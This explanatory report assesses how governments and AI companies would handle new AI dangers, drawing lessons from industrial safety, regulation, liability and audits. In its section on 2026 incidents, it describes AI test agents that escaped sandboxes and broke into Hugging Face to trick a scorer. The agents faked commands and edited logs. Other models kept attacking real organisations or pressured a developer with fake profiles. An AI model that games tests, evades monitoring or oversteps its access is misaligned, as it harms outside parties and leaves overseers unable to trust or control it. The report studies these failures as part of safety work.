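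Countries had planned to finish the annex by May 2026. In September, they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", and some delegations saw no reason to rush, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). The same month, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (Health Policy Watch, 2026) reported a warning about the delays from one of the agreement's architects. *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. The United States, which has the most advanced AI companies and a large vaccine industry, has left the WHO.

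An AI treaty might be quicker to negotiate than a pandemic treaty because fewer countries would need to join. A treaty among a handful of governments could cover most of the companies that build the most capable systems, whereas a new virus can appear almost anywhere. But those governments include the United States and China, which compete over AI more than over vaccines.

### Governments' first steps on AI

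Governments have started to regulate AI without waiting for a catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. California passed a law in 2025 that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. At the US federal level, President Biden ordered developers in 2023 to share safety test results, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. None of these laws limits how capable an AI system may be, so they are much weaker than what Soares thought necessary.

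The US response to AI's dangers in biology was also cautious. The July 2026 policy doesn't generally ban purely computational research, even to design new pathogens. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of officials will monitor the field instead. In August, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported that the administration was reviving US biosecurity work over fears of AI-enabled attacks, years after it had cut the departments responsible. Officials were therefore rebuilding some of the capacity they might need only after concern had grown.

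People may also disagree about whether an AI incident is a warning. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that an event is more likely to change minds if it is sudden, unexpected and shocking, and comes early enough for people to act. Gwern, a writer on AI, is more doubtful, because a "warning shot" is a conclusion that people draw rather than a fact they observe. Gwern gives the example of Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Some people saw its behavior as a sign of worse to come, while others saw a minor bug that the company could patch. Since a warning by definition does little damage, the second group can always point out that nothing terrible happened.

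Governments may also learn of an incident late, because companies hold most of the information about what their systems can do and how they fail. Chatham House recommends preparing in advance by setting up emergency reporting channels, drafting agreements and giving officials limited emergency powers. It expects that binding global rules to stop autonomous systems from worsening a crisis will take decades at best. If a serious AI danger develops over six or seven years, the history of pathogen research suggests that at least one major government may restrict it, though perhaps clumsily. If it develops over a few months, governments will have to rely mostly on the powers and plans they already have.

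## What do AI companies' records so far show?

AI companies build and test the most capable systems, so they will usually see a new danger before any government does. People use four kinds of record to judge how well a company would handle such a danger, and often treat all four as the same.

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Promises kept | Whether a company does what it said it would when this costs little | Whether it would keep a promise that meant falling behind its rivals |
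| Information disclosed | How much outsiders can check | Whether the practices it keeps private are good or bad |
| Incidents | That safeguards failed in practice | How often they fail, unless we know how many chances there were and how many failures nobody noticed |
| Response to incidents | How quickly a company notices a failure, and what it gives up to fix the cause | Whether it could recover from a failure of a much more powerful system |

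### The promises to the White House

In 2023, the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Apple joined in July 2024. Companies faced no penalty for breaking a promise, and the White House set up no way to check whether they kept their promises.

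Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. They gave a company a point if they found one of its own documents showing that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

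The average score was 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the study's cut-off date, while the others had signed more than 15 months before it. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. The top two were only one indicator apart, and the two researchers had initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores they gave, so the order at the top could easily have been different.

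Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Their average score on this measure was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero may only mean that the company disclosed nothing, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024 and left out leaks and press reports. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and describing security measures in detail may help people steal model weights. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three points for protecting weights, so the other companies could probably have disclosed more.

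Some high scores are weak evidence of good practice. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-made images and sound so that people can recognise them, but half of the companies made no models that generate images or sound and mostly got these points automatically. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government.

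These scores therefore measure openness at least as much as promise-keeping. They also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because a company may have planned to do the same things anyway.

### Newer rankings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, including safety tests, protection for whistleblowers and plans for extreme risks. The experts used press reports and a survey of the companies as well as the companies' own documents. The table compares the companies' 2026 scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, with those from the *AI Safety Index* (2025) and from Wang and colleagues.

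| Company | White House promises, end of 2024 | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Not scored | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | Not scored | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 1.02 | 0.47 |
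| Mistral | Not scored | Not scored | 0.33 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rank above Meta in all three columns. The scorers relied on many of the same company documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement based on separate sources would be.

Letter grades and ranks can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between the two editions because its score dropped by 0.03. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but it had been only 0.07 points behind fourth place in December. xAI's fall was larger. For the first time, it also did not return the survey, so the experts had less information about it and it lost credit on an indicator for taking part.

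The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume their official reports are true. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators. One indicator gives credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe, which measures a company's views on policy more than how carefully it develops AI. No company, including the leaders, got higher than a D+ for preparing for extreme risks.

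A second set of promises dates from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they will test their models for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. Four more companies signed later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks by March 2025.

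Publishing a framework is a minimal requirement. xAI had published one by then, yet the Future of Life Institute's experts gave the framework a D and the company a failing grade overall. Z.ai, which had signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu, still had no framework when the institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026.

### Promises that companies rewrote

The most important promise in several early frameworks was to pause development if a model became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause even if competitors do not.

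Some companies gave competition as the reason. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, allowed it to adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The argument is that a pause by one careful company does little good if less careful companies continue. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing, and the head of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But they would do so only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time and could verify that the others had stopped. The proposals didn't define what would trigger a pause.

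The companies may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but a company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it before it falls due. An assessor who later compares the company's conduct with its current framework could then find that it complied fully. Assessors should therefore compare each version of a framework with the one before, and give extra weight to any promise that would have required a large sacrifice to keep.

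Other revisions added detail. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, models used only inside the company, and misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). Meta explained more fully how it identifies risks. Legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, so some of these changes may be due more to new laws than to the voluntary promises. The institute still found frameworks that lacked numerical thresholds or didn't clearly state who decides. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group.

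Once a promise becomes law, a court can decide whether a company has broken it. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (February 2026) reported an early accusation that OpenAI had violated California's new AI safety law.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The index's evidence stopped in early June 2026, a month before the most serious incident so far. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. They ran in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. Some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

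OpenAI's technical report describes two months of warning signs:

- **May.** Agents with tasks they couldn't complete began leaving each other notes on a server meant for software packages. By 26 May some had reached the internet. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the network. Staff traced it to a hacking test and found the message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop.
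- **4–7 July.** The agents' activity crashed the server. Staff discovered that agents had gained control of it, took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they had used. The tests resumed on 7 July.
- **8–13 July.** Agents set up a new message board, escaped through a different flaw and took over parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **16–21 July.** Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on the 19th, linked the two on the 20th and told the public on the 21st.

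The tests ended nearly eight weeks after the agents first escaped to the internet. By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, according to KQED.

OpenAI admits that, in hindsight, some early signs could have led it to act sooner. It adds that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't understand the importance of the message board. Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, as it did at Texas City, and we don't know how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. But the June alert is hard to excuse on those grounds, because staff investigated it, correctly identified the cause and let the test continue.

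OpenAI's repairs in early July also resemble NASA's after Challenger. NASA fixed the failed joints but kept tolerating known faults. OpenAI blocked the routes the agents had used, but the same kinds of agent went back to the same kinds of test and found another way out within days.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside view of part of the incident. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

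The agents also tried to cover up their cheating. In more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent pretended to run one command while running another, though the cases the investigators saw were obvious trials of the method. Some agents tried to edit the records of what they had done. They changed a few logs, but the investigators didn't see them alter the logs OpenAI used to produce its transcripts.

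OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to limit the investigation to the agents' behaviour, so it didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, its response or the earlier warnings. Because nearly all the data came from 7–13 July, what we know about May and June comes mostly from OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. OpenAI's account is believable because it embarrasses the company, but it may still be incomplete.

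On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. He alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from these practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

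Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Nobody has a comparable count for other companies, so we can't tell whether 80 is a lot. Bonta also cited OpenAI's own disclosures, such as an October report that agents inside the company had been able to turn off monitoring, so the state would have had less to cite against a more secretive company.

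### Incidents at other companies

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar problems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest case was in April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins.

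A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor Irregular left Irregular's test environment connected to the internet, so these models didn't have to break out of anything. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, and they mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real. The newest of the three models stopped when it realised this, though Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

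In a similar incident, a Meta model that was supposed to hack a fictitious company broke into a real one with the same name. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) reports that Irregular had mistakenly allowed internet access in that test too. The Anthropic and Meta incidents are therefore also part of Irregular's record, and because they share a cause, together they are weaker evidence about AI companies in general than two unrelated failures would be.

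The UK government's AI Security Institute reported another case in August, in which a Claude model it was testing created fake online profiles to pressure a software developer into approving malicious code. The developer refused. Anthropic's record includes the model's behaviour but not the decision to give it internet access, which the institute made deliberately.

### What the companies did next

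Both OpenAI and Anthropic accepted some disruption to their work. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved in the break-in on 25 July, and in August it delayed the release of its next model, Astra, over fears that hackers would use it. Anthropic halted its hacking tests on the day its review found the first signs of trouble, and notified the affected organisations four days later. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

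Anthropic restarted the tests with more protection. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had been relying mainly on one safeguard, the setup of each test environment. It added an automatic monitor that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person, and asked outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before every test. These changes are better evidence of reform than a new policy document, though Anthropic itself reported them.

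Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later it blamed both, and said that the models had been reckless and had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions. It also admitted that a major security drive in the spring, which had redirected about 150 product engineers, had missed the testing environments. The revised account made Anthropic look worse, which suggests that the company was probably trying to find the cause.

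OpenAI became more open about smaller problems. In September, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would disclose unexpected behaviour by its models, and came with six new reports from the previous six months. This should give outsiders a fuller record, but it will also make OpenAI look worse than any company that reports nothing. Since OpenAI decides what to report, a fall in the number of reports could mean better models or less disclosure.

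These responses are the most relevant evidence so far about how companies would handle more powerful systems, because a company would also need to notice and stop an escaped model in a worse emergency. OpenAI and Anthropic noticed late in these cases but had time to recover. A company that takes several weeks to discover an escape may not have that time if the system can do serious damage in a day.

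### Did the scores predict the incidents?

At first sight, companies with higher scores seemed more likely to have incidents. OpenAI, the top scorer on the White House promises, had the most serious one, and Anthropic, which came first in the Future of Life Institute's index, had three break-ins. Counting Meta, three of the index's top four companies had incidents. The Philadelphia Inquirer's August account of the break-ins doesn't mention any of the other six companies in the index. Three companies picked at random from the nine would all be in the top four only about 5% of the time.

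At first, countries with high preparedness scores seemed to do worse against COVID-19, partly because they had older populations and kept better records. High-scoring AI companies also differ from the others in ways that would raise their incident counts.

One difference is that the leading companies are more exposed to testing accidents. They have some of the most capable models and put them through dangerous tests, partly because they promised to. Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for all the risks named in the White House commitments, which include hacking. A company that never tests its models' hacking skills can't have an accident during such a test, but it might release a dangerous model without knowing it.

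A company's record also depends on what it finds and reports. Anthropic discovered its incidents only because it searched its records, months after the first one. A company that had the same incidents but didn't search would appear to have a clean record.

The scores also measured little that bears directly on these accidents. The Future of Life Institute says companies rarely disclose enough about their security for outsiders to assess it. Fourteen companies, including OpenAI, didn't get the point for giving their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority, so nobody could have used this apparent warning to pick out OpenAI.

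None of this shows the scores are useless, because even a good score would be wrong about some companies. Testing whether scores predict incidents requires data on many incidents and on how many chances each company had to have one.

Anthropic has reported break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. If another company had run the same number of tests with no break-ins, it would look safer, but the difference could easily be luck. If two companies with the same underlying risk run the same number of tests and have three incidents between them, one company will have all three a quarter of the time.

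A study that counted only serious incidents would take far too long to show whether high-scoring companies have fewer of them. Suppose high-scoring companies have a serious incident in 10% of years and low-scoring companies in 20%. The study would need about 400 company-years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and nine companies would take more than 40 years to produce that much data.

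Near misses could give an answer much sooner. Companies would have to agree on what to count, such as every time a model reaches the internet from an environment that should be sealed. They would also need to report how many tests they ran and how capable the models were, so that researchers could compare companies facing similar dangers. Somebody outside each company would have to check that it had looked for near misses. Whoever scores the companies would have to do so before learning about the incidents, so that this knowledge couldn't influence the scores.

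Even then, the measured rate would apply only to models whose escapes people can detect. The agents in OpenAI's tests tried to change the records of their actions and mostly failed. If later models succeed, a company's reported rate of near misses could fall while the danger rises.

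## Which incentives produce good and bad records?

An institution's record reflects its incentives as well as its skill. A roofing firm that charges by the day loses little when it stops work in high wind. If the same firm takes a fixed-price job with a penalty for finishing late, every stop costs it money, so its clean record under the old contract is a weaker guide to how safely it will work. A forecaster therefore needs to know what the institution gained or lost by being careful in the past, and whether the same incentives will apply when the new danger arrives.

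### Pressure to produce

BP's history fits the common expectation that companies become less safe when they are under pressure to produce more or spend less. According to *Lessons Learned*, part of the 2011 report by the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill, BP sought budget cuts of 25% at the Texas City refinery in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair. Oberon Houston, a former BP engineer, was on a North Sea platform in 2003 when a gas line burst. BP was preparing to sell the field and running it as cheaply as possible. "No one's ever asked to cut corners or take a risk," Houston told the commission, but that was often the result.

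Investigators found these examples by looking into accidents, so they don't show how often companies cut costs without harm. The US nuclear industry is a better test. For decades, regulated utilities owned every commercial reactor, and their returns had little to do with how efficiently they ran the reactors. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits.

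In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that utilities kept, to remove any trend common to both. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes (a sign of a malfunction), fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, even though they produced more electricity. Hausman suggests that their owners had a financial reason to prevent faults. Nuclear plants cost little to run once they are built, so an owner selling electricity at market prices loses a lot of profit for every day that a fault keeps the plant shut.

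The improvement is doubtful, however. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. Without data from 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman published a response the same year. Neither study found the decline in safety that critics had feared, but they could not measure the risk of a meltdown directly.

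Hausman also warns that the result depends on a strict regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that it may not hold for a plant near the end of its life, whose owner has little future profit to protect. BP's North Sea platform was in a similar position, because BP would soon have no stake in the field. Pressure to produce seems most dangerous when the operator saves money now and any accident would happen later or to somebody else.

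### What voters reward

Elections give governments a reason to handle disasters well, but perhaps too little reason to prepare for them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) compared federal disaster spending in 3,141 US counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004, looking at changes within each county after allowing for national swings. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief. On average, the party gained no votes for spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and firefighter training.

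Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage before the next election and about $15 in total. They suggest several reasons why voters didn't reward it. Relief is mostly paid to particular people, such as farmers who have lost their crops, while preparedness benefits a whole community. Voters can see a cheque but not the damage a flood wall prevented. The benefit may also arrive years after the president who funded it has left office.

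Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their national surveys, most Americans wanted to spend more on it, even at the expense of relief or other programmes, and preferred candidates who supported it. Local and state ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed about as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues think voters may not hear about prevention, because journalists cover relief after a disaster but seldom cover preventive work such as a new drainage system.

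Both findings could be right. People may want prevention but fail to reward it because they don't know which politicians funded it. A president who cares only about re-election would still favour relief, at least until prevention gets more publicity.

A government's success at relief is weak evidence that it will prevent the next disaster. The US government, for example, spent heavily on COVID-19 vaccines, but Congress later dropped proposed funding for pandemic preparedness. For a technology whose worst accidents leave little time to respond, a government's record on prevention matters more than its record on relief.

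### When a regulator serves its industry

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to control. A common example is the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which oversaw US offshore drilling until 2010. It leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced the safety rules. *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* (2011), given to Congress by the two chairs of the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, says that demand for revenue and industry pressure for faster permits had often pushed MMS to put revenue and speed above safety. The government decided to split up the agency a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

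Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people often allege capture on thin evidence. They think anyone who makes the claim should do three things:

1. Explain what the public interest required, in a way that others could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this change and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

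Showing that an industry benefited from regulation isn't enough to prove capture, since companies can also benefit from rules that serve the public. Carpenter and Moss add that capture is usually a matter of degree. Under "weak" capture, the industry makes regulation less useful, but the public is still better off than it would be without regulation.

Policy at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) moved towards drilling. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* counts the congressional hearings at which MMS staff testified. From 1982 to 1995, 22 dealt with offshore regulation, but in the next 14 years only one did, and it was mainly about drilling on land. A 1995 law also waived some payments to the government for deep-water wells, although the technology to drill them safely did not yet exist.

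It is harder to show that the industry caused the change. Voters and politicians also wanted more drilling, so MMS might have done much the same without any lobbying. In polls that Carrigan cites, Americans who put the environment ahead of economic growth outnumbered those who put growth first by nearly four to one in 1990, but by early 2010 those who favoured growth were 15 percentage points ahead.

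The agency's scandals are also weaker evidence than they seem. Government investigators found that some staff had accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with industry contacts. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) reports Carrigan's reply that most of this happened in the revenue unit in Colorado, far from the regulators near the Gulf. But Carpenter and Moss cite a May 2010 news report of fraternising and drug use at an MMS office in Louisiana, where much of the regulatory work took place.

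MMS had strong incentives to encourage drilling, and the industry's spill record made drilling look safe. US offshore operations spilled about 121,000 barrels of oil from 1975 to 2009. Less than three weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, President Obama said that modern oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". The disaster released about 4.9 million barrels, some 40 times the total for the previous 35 years. Twenty of those years came before the 1995 law encouraged companies to move into deeper water, so much of the record came from a time when both the work and the incentives were different.

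The disaster changed the incentives only briefly. Congress held 13 hearings on offshore regulation in 2010 but only three in 2012. By March 2011, the public favoured economic growth over the environment by 18 points, a slightly larger margin than before the spill.

### Liability and insurance

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent that harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why this incentive works badly when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. A company with $30,000 can't lose more than $30,000, so it has no more financial reason to avoid a $100,000 accident than a $30,000 one.

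Suppose a plant has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cause $100 million of harm. A safeguard that costs $500,000 a year would halve that chance. It would prevent an average of $1 million of harm a year, so it is worth buying. Whether the owner buys it depends on the owner's assets and the legal rule. Under strict liability, the owner pays for any accident. Under a negligence rule, the owner pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, which here means installing the safeguard.

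| Owner's assets | Expected saving under strict liability | Expected saving under a negligence rule |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| $30 million | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| $20 million | $200,000 | $400,000 |

The richest owner buys the safeguard under both rules, and the poorest buys it under neither. The owner with $30 million buys it only under the negligence rule, because the safeguard then removes its liability instead of halving the chance of having to pay. The negligence rule has this advantage only if courts can decide what reasonable care is, which may be difficult for a new technology.

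Insurance can help, but companies with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the owner with $30 million bought $100 million of cover, 70% of its premium would pay for losses it could otherwise escape through bankruptcy. Governments can make insurance compulsory. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) found that this tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful if they can't. In the example, full cover would cost about $2 million a year without the safeguard and $1 million with it. An insurer that can check for the safeguard will charge the lower price only if it is in place, so the owner will install it. If the insurer can't check, the owner pays the same premium either way and saves money by leaving the safeguard out.

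A 2001 Texas law provides good evidence that these incentives affect conduct. It required oil and gas companies to buy insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. Insurers set the premiums partly by each company's safety history, according to the American Economic Association. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small companies then produced less and had substantially better environmental results. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some of the improvement may have come from the riskiest small companies leaving the business. Even so, small companies' earlier results would have been a poor guide to their results under the law.

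Offshore drilling had a weaker version of these incentives. Federal law capped a company's liability for spill damages at $75 million. Graham and Reilly thought this gave oil companies little reason to improve safety. The cap didn't apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule, so a careless company couldn't count on it. BP set aside $20 billion to compensate people and businesses, but Graham and Reilly pointed out that a smaller company might have gone bankrupt long before paying for all the damage.

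A large AI company can afford to compensate customers for bad financial advice, so liability gives it a reason to prevent such mistakes. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and insurers are already excluding much smaller AI risks from their policies. A good record on ordinary harms may therefore be partly due to a financial incentive that is far too weak for the worst harms.

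### Reasons to hide failures

Some rewards for safety also discourage people from reporting injuries. Suppose each of 20 roofers gets a $500 bonus if nobody on the crew has a recorded injury that year. A roofer who reports a sprained wrist costs the crew $10,000, and everyone knows who reported it. The bonus may encourage people to work more carefully or to keep quiet about injuries, and an outsider can't tell which from a clean record.

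Offshore drilling may show the effect of such pressures on a whole industry. Graham and Reilly found that the United States had a higher reported rate of deaths per hour worked than Britain, Norway, Canada or Australia, but a lower reported rate of injuries. Different definitions of an injury could explain part of this, but deaths are much harder to hide, and Graham and Reilly concluded that American companies were probably leaving out many injuries.

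Fear of punishment can have the same effect as a bonus. In a survey of Deepwater Horizon's crew that Transocean commissioned weeks before the explosion, 46% of respondents thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. They were describing other people's fears as well as their own, so the share who were afraid to report may have been smaller. The surveyors still rated the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management.

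Whole companies face similar incentives. After California cited OpenAI's disclosures in its lawsuit, a rival could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. Liability can therefore make a company both more careful and more secretive. Secrecy is a bigger problem for near misses than for disasters, because outsiders usually notice a disaster.

### Competition between AI companies

AI companies have said publicly that their precautions depend partly on their rivals. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to a less careful rival. OpenAI said it would confirm that the danger had changed before doing so, and that it would announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that its models would add little risk if a rival's were already dangerous. Both companies'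 support for a pause in 2026 also depended on their competitors stopping.

Each company's reasoning is defensible, but together these policies could let the least careful company weaken everyone's precautions. Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance of dropping an important safeguard on their own initiative. If they decide independently, each has a 90% chance of keeping it. If all five drop it as soon as one does, each company's chance of keeping it falls to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. OpenAI's conditions should make it less likely that all five drop the safeguard, but they still make OpenAI's conduct harder to predict from its own record alone.

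Competition didn't clearly make nuclear plants less safe, which is an encouraging precedent for AI. Competition could also make AI safer in some ways, since a business will probably switch to another AI system if the one it bought leaks confidential data. But a nuclear plant that closes for repairs can sell the same electricity when it reopens, while an AI company that stops for three months may lose its customers to a rival. Nuclear operators also had a regulator that could shut them down.

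A company's past sacrifices show only the minimum it was willing to give up. If a company delays a model for safety reasons at a cost of $50 million, that is little evidence that it would accept the same delay when a rival is about to release a better model and the cost might be $500 million. After the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI delayed a model and Anthropic paused some of its training for several weeks. Both had just had embarrassing failures and had good reason to look careful. Neither case shows whether they would accept a year's delay while a competitor moved ahead.

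The weakened pledges to pause already suggest that companies drop costly promises first, though they may have had other reasons, such as finding the original thresholds hard to apply. Even so, precautions taken under mild competition are most likely to continue if they are cheap or help sell the product, such as tests that make a model more reliable. For expensive precautions, assessors should look at what a company did when its rivals were close. Holding back a model while behind is much better evidence than doing so with a comfortable lead.

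## Which oversight arrangements improve performance and keep records truthful?

Outside oversight can make an institution safer or make its record easier to believe, and it can do either without the other. An inspector who makes a roofing firm replace its worn harnesses improves safety, even if buyers never hear about the visit. If an auditor checks the firm's injury log against hospital bills, the log becomes easier to believe, even if the roofers work exactly as before. One experiment in India tested both effects together.

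### Who pays the auditor?

The state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year and report it to the regulator. The factories choose and pay the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that factories often paid less than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably never took them.

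With the regulator's help, the researchers put about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, nearly twice what the other factories reported paying.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
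4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits wrongly showed a factory meeting the pollution limit, often by a suspiciously small margin. The new rules cut such false reports by 80%, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

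The factories under the new rules also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. The dirtiest ones improved most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. Accurate reports might have had much less effect if nobody had been willing to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, repeat measurements would do little if factories could still reward lenient auditors by rehiring them. Pollution is also easy to check, because a second engineer can put the same instrument in the same pipe. An auditor's opinion that a safety plan is adequate would be much harder to check.

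### Inspections and publicity

Random inspections appear to prevent injuries, although the size of the effect is uncertain. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California firms that a safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar firms that it had not inspected. Relative to the uninspected firms, injuries at the inspected firms fell 9.4% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%) and the cost of injuries fell 26%, with no sign of lost jobs or sales.

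The researchers didn't know which firms had been in the lottery but not picked, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves. The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence "moderate" for this reason.

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme with records of the whole lottery. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supported the work, reports that the study covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. Inspections reduced injuries that led to days off work by about 4% over four years, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). About a quarter of the workplaces that weren't picked were inspected within three years anyway, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

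*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published version, gives a larger estimate of 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. The 4% estimate is safer to use because the researchers committed to that analysis in advance. Even at 4%, each inspection prevented 0.8 injuries and cost the agency about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per injury prevented.

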